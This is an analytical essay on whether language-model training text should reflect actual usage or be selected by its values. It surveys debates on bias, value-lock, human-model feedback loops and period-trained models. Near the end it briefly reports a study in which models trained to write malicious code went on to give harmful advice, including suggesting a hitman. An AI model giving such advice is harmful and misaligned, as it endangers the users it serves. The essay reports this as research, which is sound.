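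Audits can also reveal effects that developers may not have expected, such as the C4 blocklist's removal of pages about same-sex marriage. Defenders of the list now have to argue that its benefit is worth this loss, though the finding doesn't prove that the list was a mistake.

Measuring the loss makes that argument more precise. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,600 hateful pages and 3,920 harmless ones, so a developer who deletes everything flagged loses 2.45 harmless pages for each hateful page removed. By the rule above, deletion is worthwhile only if keeping a hateful page is more than 2.45 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Even if two developers agree on every figure in the audit, one who thinks it ten times as bad should delete the pages, while one who thinks it only twice as bad should keep them or look for a better detector.

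Finally, audits help outsiders hold developers to account. Luccioni and Viviano call transparency about corpora a prerequisite for holding language models accountable. Poibeau wants developers to publish their filtering strategies, even for commercial systems, and warns that someone could use the same techniques to put an ideology into a model. Disclosure gives people something definite to ask the developer to justify, though it isn't itself a public justification. A list of filters is probably not enough, and outsiders would learn much more from a published sample of the rejected pages.

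## What is the case for training on language as people use it?

A corpus may show how people talk, but that alone doesn't mean a model should learn to talk that way. Defenders of training on actual usage have therefore argued mostly from what people need a language model to do. The best-known defence is a reply to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the critique by Bender, Gebru and colleagues.

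### Goldberg's objection

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and urged people to read it, but he had two complaints. The first was that model size is irrelevant, since a small model trained on bad text has the same faults. The second was that the paper presented a political opinion as if nobody could disagree. He read its section on risks and harms as saying that a good model reflects the world as its authors think it should be, and he called their outlook North American and left-leaning. He thought it at least as valid for a model to "reflect how the language is actually being used".

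His first reason is that a model trained without slurs can't recognise them, so a toxicity detector built on it will let very toxic messages through. This is a good reason to include slurs in the training text, but not necessarily as often as they occur on the web. If a slur makes up one in ten million words of a trillion-word corpus, it occurs 100,000 times, and a developer who removed nine-tenths of those occurrences would still have 10,000. Only experiments can show how many a model needs. A developer could also build the detector on a separate model with its own training text.

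Scholars have a stronger reason to want the original frequencies. Goldberg mentions researchers who compare texts from different sources, study political discourse, or learn about past societies from what people wrote. Someone who wants to know which of two newspapers writes "woman doctor" more often will get a wrong answer if a developer has removed some uses of the phrase. But this researcher needs a separate model or corpus for each newspaper, so a single model of the whole web would be little help.

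Goldberg's third case is fiction. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories, Salinger's characters swear, and the Wu-Tang Clan use a racial slur in their lyrics, so Goldberg asks why a model shouldn't be able to write such things. He accepts that this language is out of place in some settings, perhaps most, but he doubts that the problem should be handled in the language model rather than in the application built on it. He also suggests there could be two kinds of language model, both legitimate.

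The drawback of leaving the limits to applications is that every application developer then has to add them. Deery and Bailey point out that people may build a publicly released model into countless products that its developers never hear about. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without limits. Rogers replies to Goldberg that developers can both filter outputs and select data, and that which works better is an empirical question. Rogers adds that filtering outputs still requires studying data. To test a filter, someone has to identify the unwanted language, collect examples of it, and check that they don't overlap with the training text.

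### Did the paper demand this?

The day after publishing his criticism, Goldberg added a note explaining that he had read the paper's section on harms as instructions for how models should behave. One could also read it as advice about what a careful user should know before deciding what to include. He wrote that readers who took it as advice probably already agreed with him, except about the charge of one-sidedness.

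Several commenters thought it was advice. One pointed out that the section's warnings are conditional, describing what follows if a model produces abusive text and people read it. Another objected that the paper never makes the demands Goldberg attacks, and that its authors had raised many of the same objections in earlier work. The conditional wording supports these commenters, though a long list of harms does suggest that developers should prevent them.

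Goldberg clarified his position in a longer exchange with a commenter writing as Madame Pratolungo, who accused him of treating "the data as it is" as if it were the world as it is. He answered that he had chosen the word "data" deliberately, and claimed only that text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit.

This answer avoids the sampling problem, because a claim about Reddit doesn't depend on how well Reddit represents everyone else. But it makes the model useful to fewer people. Pratolungo accepted that an anthropologist of Reddit would want such a model, but asked about someone looking for reliable information about Muslims. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent. Goldberg had already agreed that many applications must take care not to hurt minority groups, but he was not convinced that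 developers should deal with this in the language model.

He also conceded that models don't accurately reproduce even their own training text, since they tend to over-represent common events and under-represent rare ones. He regards this as a defect developers should fix. By that standard, a model that exaggerates the gender skew in its training text, as OLMo 7B slightly did, is faulty even if nobody objects to the skew itself.

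Another commenter, Roman Werpachowski, defended large collections because small ones can miss small groups entirely. For example, a random sample of 1,000 people in Germany would include none of the country's Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000, about half the time. Werpachowski also warned that hand-picking data can replace chance omissions with researchers' prejudices. A curator who knows about the Sorbs can add their writing, but not that of groups nobody on the project has thought of.

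### A camera that blurs wrongdoing

Deery and Bailey give the most developed philosophical version of the argument. They imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable in a scene. If someone photographs a robbery with it, the robber's face comes out as a smudge, and the police can't use the picture. A recorder that cleaned up a boss's sexist remarks would be just as useless to an employee who wanted to complain about them.

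Deery and Bailey argue that there can be value in having a language model work more like a camera than like a person. We expect a camera to show the world accurately, but we hold people to norms about what they should say. We don't excuse a sexist comment because it faithfully reflects how the speaker's friends talk.

Deery and Bailey illustrate this with word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. A program can solve analogies by arithmetic on these lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a program completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Deery and Bailey consider this answer normatively incorrect precisely because it reflects how people use the words. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the example is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs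 of this kind often can't return a word from the question. If this one couldn't, "computer programmer" was not an available answer.

An accurate record can also be evidence of injustice. If an image search for "CEO" overstates the share of CEOs who are women, a user may not notice how few women run companies, and someone campaigning for change loses a piece of evidence. Deery and Bailey doubt that search results were accurate to begin with, and they don't conclude that Google was wrong to change its results.

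The comparison with cameras has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Kodak developed its colour film by matching skin tones to a picture of a white model, so darker skin came out badly. The people who made the film thought it was accurate, and developers could make the same mistake about a web corpus. A camera also records one scene, whereas a corpus mixes texts in proportions somebody chose. And the evidence doesn't have to be in the model, because someone who keeps the original text can count its stereotypes exactly, while a model gives only an approximation. The argument from evidence therefore supports preserving the text, and perhaps training a model on it for research, more than it supports training a public assistant on it.

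When an accurate model would cause harm, Deery and Bailey usually prefer to correct its output. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. The judges may still be prejudiced, but they can't see whether the violinist is a woman. Removing prejudice from the model itself has practical problems. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that a leading method for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid the bias. Such changes can also make a model worse at tasks like classifying text.

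In 2022, Deery and Bailey considered it impractical to remove bias from the training text because there was so much text. Developers have since labelled corpora of trillions of tokens by topic and quality, so the amount of text is less of an obstacle, though labels for hate remain unreliable.

### When does the dilemma arise?

Correcting the output still leaves a choice. An accurate answer may spread a prejudice, while a corrected one may withhold useful information. Deery and Bailey call this the bias dilemma, and argue that it arises in only one of four possible cases:

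| | Morally acceptable output | Morally wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about how people use language | "Utopia-land": nothing to correct | "Dilemma-land": correcting it costs accuracy |
| Inaccurate | "Fantasy-land": acceptable, but out of touch with real usage | "Disaster-land": no accuracy to lose by correcting it |

Accuracy and acceptability conflict only when a model produces unacceptable output because the model is accurate. If the model is inaccurate, the developer can correct the output without losing accurate information. If an unacceptable output has some other cause, the developer should deal with that cause.

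In the nurse example, "she" follows "the nurse said" 84 percent of the time in the corpus, but a program that sharpens the model's probabilities may write "she" 96.5 percent of the time. Lowering that figure to 84 percent makes the output both more accurate and less stereotyped. Lowering it further makes the output less accurate about the corpus, and only then does anyone have to decide whether the change is worth it. Models tend to exaggerate common patterns, so many complaints about biased models may be about exaggeration that can be corrected without losing accuracy.

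Whether a model is accurate also depends on whose language it is supposed to reflect. Deery and Bailey read Bender and colleagues as saying that models trained on web text are inaccurate about language users in general, so nobody can defend the models' prejudices as accurate. But the models may be accurate about the platforms the text came from. Better sampling wouldn't remove the dilemma, because historical bias would remain.

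Deery and Bailey think there is no way to reach Utopia-land while people still express prejudice in the text that models learn from. They accept that a model in Fantasy-land may sometimes be preferable, because its output could help stop a prejudice from spreading.

### Live captions and conversation

How far a developer should correct the output depends on the task. If someone says "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", a speech recognition system should transcribe exactly those words. Deery and Bailey imagine watching a Donald Trump speech without sound and relying on the live captions. If the captions turned the speech into an eloquent discourse on feminism, viewers couldn't hold him to account for what he said.

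Selecting the training text can cause such errors without anyone intending to censor the captions. A traditional speech recogniser combines two kinds of evidence, how well each candidate word fits the sound and how likely a language model considers it in that context. Multiplying the two ratios gives the overall odds. Suppose the sound fits a slur 20 times as well as it fits a similar harmless word, and in this context people use the harmless word four times as often. Then the odds are

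20 × 1/4 = 5 to 1 in favour of the slur,

and the caption is correct. If the developers have removed so many slurs that the language model considers the harmless word 100 times as likely, the odds become

20 × 1/100 = 1 to 5,

and the system prints the harmless word. It has become an iBlur for speech.

Translation allows a little more choice, because a sentence usually has several acceptable translations, but a sexist sentence should still be sexist in the other language. Accuracy and fairness can also require the same translation. Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish passage about John's brother, who is a nurse. It produced "She is a nurse", which was both a stereotype and a mistake.

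A dialogue system is at the other extreme. If a user asks how obedient a proper wife should be, it should never reply with the sentence about slaves, however many web pages contain it. But if the user asks what Aristotle said on the subject, Deery and Bailey think that it may report the view as his. (They describe the sentence itself as a broad paraphrase of passages in the *Oeconomica*.)

Both products could use the same base model with different limits on the output, as Goldberg proposed. Even a company that builds only a dialogue system has to meet some of the same needs as captioners, because people also ask general-purpose assistants to transcribe, translate and summarise. The assistant has to reproduce an offensive sentence in one request and refuse to endorse it in the next, so it must have learned such language and be able to tell the two requests apart.

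### Predicting what people do

If post-training makes a model behave as people think it should, it may make the model worse at predicting what people actually do. Shapira and colleagues tested this in the study of games mentioned earlier. They took 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, and compared how well they predicted 10,050 decisions by human players. Most of the games lasted several rounds. In bargaining, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each delay. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product, and the buyer gradually learns whether to trust the seller.

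The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to the moment when a person had to decide. They then read off the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", without having the model write anything. A model did well if its probability of accepting was high where people accepted and low where they refused. Pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted answers didn't count, nor did pairs in which both models predicted poorly. These are the results for the remaining pairs, with the single decisions for comparison:

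| Type of decision | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first four rows account for the 213 wins in 235 comparisons. The base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same prompt, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the result.

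The reversal in the last two rows suggests that post-training doesn't simply damage a model's ability to predict people. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people often choose roughly as theory recommends when a decision stands alone, but bluff, bear grudges and return favours once they have a history with an opponent. Human raters tend to reward fair and cooperative answers, so post-training leads models to underestimate how often people make less admirable moves.

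The standard formula for this kind of post-training shows how that can happen. The new probability of an answer x is proportional to

old probability of x × e^(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for the answer and β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. Suppose people in some situation cooperate 60 percent of the time and retaliate 40 percent, and the base model has learned this. If the reward for cooperating is high enough to multiply its odds by four, the new probability of cooperating is

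(0.6 × 4) / (0.6 × 4 + 0.4) = 86 percent.

Retaliation falls to 14 percent. This may be an improvement in an assistant, but it is a poor forecast of what people will do.

The study has some limits. The human players faced language models instead of other people, though they either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible. The researchers could test only models with public weights, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

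More importantly, the study tested post-training, not data selection. The base models were trained on text that developers had already filtered, so their success doesn't show that unfiltered text makes better predictors. The study does support part of the view that developers should deal with conduct after pretraining, because post-training evidently can move a model from describing people toward approved behaviour. But anyone who wants a model that describes people also needs to keep the base model, which fits Goldberg's suggestion of two kinds of language model.

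### Models of the past

In 2021 Goldberg reported hearing from historians and sociologists who would be very interested in a model that kept all the biases of its sources. Several teams have since built such models by training them only on text from before a chosen date.

Asking a modern model to write like someone from the past would be easier, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a current model given examples of period prose did not write in a consistent period style. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical text. They tentatively conclude that simulating past perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. If so, correcting a model's output is not enough for this purpose.

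*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918. It also reports that Ranke-4B, a family of models from 2025, was trained on 80 billion tokens and has cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They want to test, among other things, whether a model can anticipate later events or inventions. They warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can offend, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that they chose not to sanitise the text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese, gives a similar warning about views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, and says the model is for research.

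Training only on text from before a certain date is a drastic form of curation, but it selects by date, not by attitude. Later text is also hard to exclude completely. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, yet the model could answer a question about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library records that date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes through the filter. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an early version wrote in listicles.

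Luo and colleagues also found that models do better on the kind of language they learned from. They took a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, dropped the questions that needed modern knowledge, and had another model rewrite some of the rest in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Qwen3-4B still scored higher, and the rewriting may have made some questions harder. But its 12-point drop on scenes like baking at a hearth suggests that a model trained on present-day text doesn't capture English in general.

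Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that these models are not accurate about the past either. They argue that talkie presents a narrow slice of published English as a voice from 1930. Its sources are probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, they say, though they can't check because its makers haven't released the training text. They quote one answer in which talkie refuses to let a Black professor teach its child, and another that calls women intellectually inferior. A casual user could take these for what everyone believed at the time. Talkie's makers had described guardrails as putting a thumb on the scale, and the critics reply that the choice of sources had already biased the model.

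Part of this complaint is about the label. "Printed English up to 1930" would be more accurate than "an LM from 1930", though Levine and colleagues list the kinds of publication they used and say they want to add other languages. TypewriterLM has the same problem. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.68 percent of its text, and most of its sources date from the nineteenth century. Court proceedings, a rare record of ordinary people's speech, make up 0.07 percent. Luo and colleagues therefore say that TypewriterLM reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

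A better label would answer only part of the objection. Polay and colleagues point out that much of what people said and wrote never reached print, and that libraries have yet to digitise much of what did. Most digitised handwriting has no transcription. A model can accurately represent the surviving print, but nobody has the text to train one that represents everybody alive in 1930.

### First show what the corpus represents

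Rogers calls Goldberg's argument "completely valid" and adds a condition. Researchers who study the world as it is should not remove racist comments from a representative sample, but they first have to show that the sample represents what they want to study. Rogers accepts GPT-2's training set of pages linked from Reddit as a sample for studying Reddit users' worldview. But these pages do not represent the general population, so Rogers concludes that GPT-2 is not a general-purpose language model.

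Training on language as people use it can take more work than developers usually put into their data, because they first have to define a population of speakers, as linguists do, and then check the corpus against it. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* observes that today's commercial models learn from medieval Persian poetry and Victorian advertisements as well as Reddit posts. Nobody has ever spoken a language with that mixture, so even a model that reproduced it perfectly would not describe any group of speakers.

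Rogers also limits the argument to research. Most developers build systems to perform a task, and the natural mix of language may not suit that purpose, even if they could collect it. In daily life people mostly ask about the time and the weather, so a system trained on questions in those proportions would have few examples of other questions to learn from.

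## What is the case for choosing text by the values it carries?

Supporters of choosing text by its values also start from how people use language models, but they focus more on how the output affects readers. Bender and colleagues describe the possible harms at length.

### Harm to readers and bystanders

Advocates of choosing text by its values worry about some patterns that contain no offensive words. A writer who calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" treats the sexism as normal and the woman as childish. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" can refer to the same people, but each phrase expresses a position. A model trained on such text learns these patterns along with the grammar, and filtering text with a word list won't remove them.

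When a language model produces text that stereotypes a group, readers who belong to that group may feel insulted or suffer from stereotype threat, the psychological effect of being reminded of a stereotype about oneself. Other readers may pick up the stereotype and discriminate against people who never saw the text. If a developer builds the model into a search engine or a document classifier, the people it affects may not know that a language model was involved.

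Bender and colleagues don't show how often any of this happens. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, reports having great difficulty finding systematic studies of real-world harm from biased models, even after asking experts. Many studies show that models have biases, but they rely on laboratory tests and describe the harm as "potential". Resnik thinks the problem is serious but considers it fair to ask for better evidence.

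Resnik replies that other industries don't wait for proof of harm. A drug that looks dangerous in early tests may never reach patients, and in the United States even a toaster oven carries a safety label. This is a good reason to be cautious about releasing a model. But a drug company that discovers a risk can also change the dose, so the comparison doesn't favour selecting the training text over other precautions.

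People also disagree about what counts as harm. Bender and colleagues cite research in which men and women differed significantly in their judgements of sexual harassment online, so any definition written into a program will match some people's judgements and not others'. They conclude that writing one is a political act, even for developers who only want to keep things as they are. This means developers can't avoid taking sides, but it doesn't help them choose a definition. People probably disagree less about threats and racial abuse than about the phrase "illegal immigrants", so the argument from harm is strongest for the worst text and weaker for the subtle patterns that no word list can catch.

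### Old text and new attitudes

A corpus also preserves the attitudes of the time when it was written. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that a model trained on older text keeps older, less inclusive ways of talking in use after many people have abandoned them. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would not reflect the new articles or the changed view of the old events.

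In 2021, they thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up. Cost is less of an obstacle now, since Resnik puts the usual gap between commercial releases at several months to a year. But a new model still learns mostly from old text. Suppose a corpus covers ten years, with the same amount of writing about some subject each year, and everyone adopts a new term tomorrow. If the developer keeps all the old text, the new term will account for

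1 / (10 + 1) = 9 percent

of the uses after one year, and it will take ten years to reach half.

A developer can shorten the delay by giving recent text more weight. This selects text by date, and anyone who wants a model to reflect current usage should welcome it too. Selecting by values goes further than this only when the developer favours some of today's competing attitudes over others.

Text chosen for its values also becomes dated, because a corpus assembled in 2026 to express good attitudes will express what its makers thought good in 2026. Attitudes can also get worse, and then the older text would be the better influence. Bender and colleagues suggest training the model further on carefully chosen newer text and testing whether it has picked up the new ways of describing things. That would help keep the model current, but someone would have to keep choosing new text.

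### What people expect of a speaker

A model that transcribes speech may only record how people talk, but an assistant that answers questions is more like a speaker, and we don't excuse a speaker's prejudice because others talk the same way. Resnik imagines a party where a guest assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is. The statistics may support the guest, but most people would still find the assumption inappropriate. A model that follows word frequencies can make the same assumption about thousands of people a day.

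Some defenders of language models answer that people are biased too. Resnik replies that we don't overlook a colleague's racism because the colleague is productive, and that a model's bias comes from its design, which people can change. We also have long experience with one another's prejudices. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, talk to their children about what to expect from the police. Users have little comparable experience with language models and no reliable way to find out what to expect.

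The argument works better if a speaker's duties belong to the company that offers the assistant, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. Assigning those duties to the program is odd. Bender and colleagues deny that a language model means anything by its output, and they worry that such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it.

A harder objection is that speakers' duties concern what they say, not what they have read. A historian of fascism may read thousands of pages of racist abuse because the job requires it, and still speak decently. By the same reasoning, a company could pretrain on everything, then use post-training to teach the assistant how to behave.

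The comparison with a historian is imperfect because a person can read abuse and reject it, while pretraining rewards a model for predicting abuse just as it does for any other text. Post-training may then hide what the model learned. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which post-trained models described African Americans with words like "intelligent" and "ambitious" but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English. An assistant that is polite about a group but judges its members unfairly gives users less warning than an openly rude one. The study is evidence that post-training can fail, but only experiments can show whether choosing different text would work better.

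### Do people pick up what models write?

A popular model trained on a prejudiced book can repeat its prejudice to millions of people who have never heard of the book. Rogers notes that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day in 2021. Rogers expects people to learn from model-generated text as they do from any other, because they can learn a word from a single encounter and learn common patterns more easily than rare ones. Bender and colleagues add that this text can end up in later training corpora.

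How far such a loop would go depends mainly on whether people change how they write. Suppose writers use some stereotyped phrase 60 percent of the time when they have a choice, and a model trained on their text exaggerates this by multiplying the odds by 1.5. The model then uses the phrase 69 percent of the time. If a quarter of the next corpus is the model's output, the phrase's share there is

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.69 = 62 percent.

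The next model starts from 62 percent, and so on. If people keep writing as before, the share in the corpus levels off at about 63 percent. But if people move a tenth of the way toward the model's usage each round, their own share reaches about 70 percent after ten rounds and keeps rising.

There is now good evidence that people adopt a model's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined 737,083 hours of unscripted talk from podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, they built a comparison from other words whose popularity followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above the comparison. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more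 common.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but warns that the words may already have been spreading and that its data can't establish the cause. The podcast study's comparison words partly address this problem. The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of other tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent.

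Language models can shift people's opinions as well as their vocabulary, and opinions matter more. Words like "mug" are harmless, and people can drop a word once they notice it. By the end of the podcast data, "delve" had fallen 15 percent below its comparison in science and technology, as more people came to recognise it as a sign of machine-written text. In two experiments described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that made slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their views moved toward the assistant's, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, those who saw a machine-written summary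 above or among their search results reported attitudes closer to the summary's.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant can change writers' opinions without their feeling pushed. The writers it studied accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant decided which ideas they saw. Its conclusions apply mainly to assistants with a built-in opinion, though, and the researchers in the autocomplete experiments likewise chose the slant themselves. These studies show that slanted output can change people's minds, but not that a model picks up a strong enough slant from ordinary web text to do so.

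One experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by Glickman and Sharot (2024), followed a bias from people to a neural network and back to people. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as sad 65 percent of the time. New participants answered "sad" 50 percent of the time before interacting with the network. They then saw its answer after giving each of their own, and by the last round they answered "sad" 61 percent of the time. The bias didn't grow when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

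The network was an image classifier, but the reason it exaggerated is relevant to language models. Glickman and Sharot trained it again on accurate labels with a skew of three percentage points, and its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same skew, it answered "sad" every time. The random labels were unrelated to the images, so it always gave the more common answer, as a chatbot does if it always picks the most likely word. Glickman and Sharot also report that an accurate system improved people's judgements.

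Feedback therefore magnifies good influences as well as bad ones. This is a problem for the argument, because if a company selects text for mistaken values, its model will spread those just as widely. Yakura and colleagues worry that a few large providers could influence culture without anyone noticing. Rogers points out that models will influence people whatever text developers use. But a deliberate choice can push everyone in one direction, while the accidental biases of many sources may partly cancel out. The argument is safest when the aim is to avoid spreading attitudes that hardly anyone would defend.

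Some patterns people copy don't come from the pretraining text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the research on words like "delve" and reports that training data doesn't explain their overuse, which probably comes from human ratings in post-training. If so, choosing better web pages would not have stopped "delve" from spreading to podcasts.

The variety of ideas may also shrink, even if nobody objects to any single opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found a loss of conceptual diversity around the release of new model versions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper presents this as partial support for the idea that people and models can entrench each other's false beliefs. A developer who responds by deleting training text could reduce variety further, which is one reason to consider adding text instead.

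### What archives collect

Archivists have been deciding what to keep for much longer than developers have. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, contrast archivists' methods with the "laissez-faire" habit of taking whatever is online. An archive starts from a written statement of its mission. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for instance, exists to document women's lives. A more specific policy then sets out what to collect and where to look, and archivists assess whether each collection fits. They record these decisions so that later users can see why something is there.

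Archives used to have the same gaps as web corpora. Until social history became popular in the 1960s, they mostly kept the papers of governments and the elite. Since then, many have sought records of the people they had missed, and communities have set up their own archives. Some funders send digitising equipment to rural areas. The platform Mukurtu lets indigenous communities upload their own material, label it in their own terms and control who may see it.

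Jo and Gebru apply these methods to GPT-2's training corpus, eight million documents that Reddit users had linked to. They suggest that committees with outside experts could decide whether to include sensitive or extremist material. They also propose a second corpus to collect the English of Americans who rarely write online, across class, education, age and immigration status. Its staff could use existing community archives and record oral histories in places with little internet access.

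Cost is an obvious difficulty, as Jo and Gebru acknowledge. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Recording and transcribing 100,000 hours, an enormous project by the standards of oral history, would produce 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent of a six-trillion-token mix like Olmo 3's. Those tokens could still matter a great deal for a dialect or region that is almost absent from the web.

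The more fundamental worry is that careful selection gives archivists power over what everyone else gets to read. Jo and Gebru answer that several layers of review spread this power among more people than if one engineer assembled the dataset, and that outside bodies can audit the results. This is convincing if the alternative is a single engineer. But a committee whose members share an outlook may bring no wider a range of views than the engineer, and its decisions could seem more authoritative than they should.

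An archive also need not favour text that expresses good attitudes. An archive of twentieth-century wars would be a poor one if it left out the propaganda. The comparison with archives therefore supports choosing training text for a stated purpose, which may or may not require selecting it by the values it carries.

### Adding voices and removing abuse

Rogers distinguishes choosing text by what it says, by how it says it, and by who is speaking. Adding text from neglected groups is mainly a choice about who is speaking. Someone who wants a corpus to describe actual usage has reason to support it, because leaving those groups out makes the description wrong. Removing offensive text is a choice about what the text says or how it says it, and requires a judgement about the attitudes it expresses. Text can also be added because of its attitude. Google's Project Respect, for example, collected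 positive statements about LGBTQ people to balance the negative ones online.

Bender and colleagues want developers to decide what to include in training data. They criticise haphazard attempts to filter out bad text afterwards, which can also remove text in which marginalised groups reclaim slurs and describe themselves positively.

A made-up example shows what each method costs. Suppose 100 pages in a corpus mention a small religious group. Sixty are hostile, 20 are neutral, and 20 are by members of the group describing abuse they have suffered. A filter removes 48 of the hostile pages, but also ten of the members' accounts, because they quote the insults. The hostile share falls to

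12 / (12 + 20 + 10) = 29 percent.

To reach the same share by adding text, the developer would need 110 new pages that aren't hostile, more than the whole corpus originally had on the group. Filtering takes far less work, but it removes the accounts of half the people who described the abuse. A third option, repeating the 40 pages that aren't hostile nearly four times each, takes little work and deletes nothing, but it adds no new writers.

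Adding friendly pages also leaves all 60 hostile pages in the corpus. A model learns what tends to follow a given opening, so it may still follow a hostile first sentence with more hostility, however many friendly pages are added. Adding text changes a model's answers to neutral questions more than its responses to deliberate provocation.

Critics of removal also say that a cleaned corpus hides injustice. Jo and Gebru give the extreme example of Gestapo officers who burned their records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. A developer who leaves a page out of a training corpus doesn't destroy it, and a model can learn that a newspaper was racist from a historian's book as well as from the newspaper. This defence of removal works only if the filter keeps the historian's book and the victims' accounts. The detectors described earlier often flag reports of hate speech as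 hate speech, so for now the risk of losing such texts is the strongest practical objection to large-scale removal.

The aims of including neglected speakers and removing offensive text can also conflict. Interviews with elderly people in remote towns, for example, would probably include opinions and words that a toxicity filter is designed to catch. A developer with both aims has to decide whether to keep those passages. The archivists' approach suggests keeping them, with a record of who said them and when.

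### Would better text cure the bias?

Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from the way language models learn, and that attempts to repair it are like squeezing a balloon, which bulges out somewhere else. The argument starts from three statements that are true, at least statistically, in the United States today: nurses work in healthcare, tend to wear blue on the job, and tend to choose dresses for formal events. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two statements only happen to be true. Nobody minds if a program relies on the link with blue clothes, but in many situations it would be wrong to rely on the link with dresses.

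Definitions, harmless regularities and stereotypes about nurses all make some words appear near "nurse" more often than others. Resnik argues that a model that learns only from such frequencies has no basis for telling the three apart. It can also connect words that never appear together. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely occur in the same passage, but "outnumbered" occurs with both, so a model can link them. A developer who deletes every sentence that states a stereotype may still leave the stereotype in place, because thousands of unobjectionable sentences connect the same words indirectly.

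Resnik doesn't think training on human ratings solves the problem. It replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of far fewer raters, and developers limit how much it can change a model because too large a change would damage the model's other abilities.

Resnik admits that this argument is not a proof. One objection is that people also write about stereotypes as stereotypes, so a model could learn the difference from text. Resnik answers that a model may be able to describe the difference without relying on it, as the study of dialect prejudice suggests. Resnik also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write malicious code and found that the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, in one case suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Resnik takes this as a sign of how little anyone knows about what models have learned.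 But it may also mean that the models had already grouped different kinds of harmful conduct together, which would count against the claim that they can't tell harmful patterns from others.

If Resnik is right, selecting text by its values can't guarantee a model free of harmful bias. The word "she" follows "nurse" in polite, well-meant writing too, so removing abuse hardly affects that pattern. A developer could balance the pronouns, but would have to do the same for every other association that someone might object to, including those nobody has thought of yet. Resnik would prefer to design systems that store what a word means separately from what usually accompanies it.

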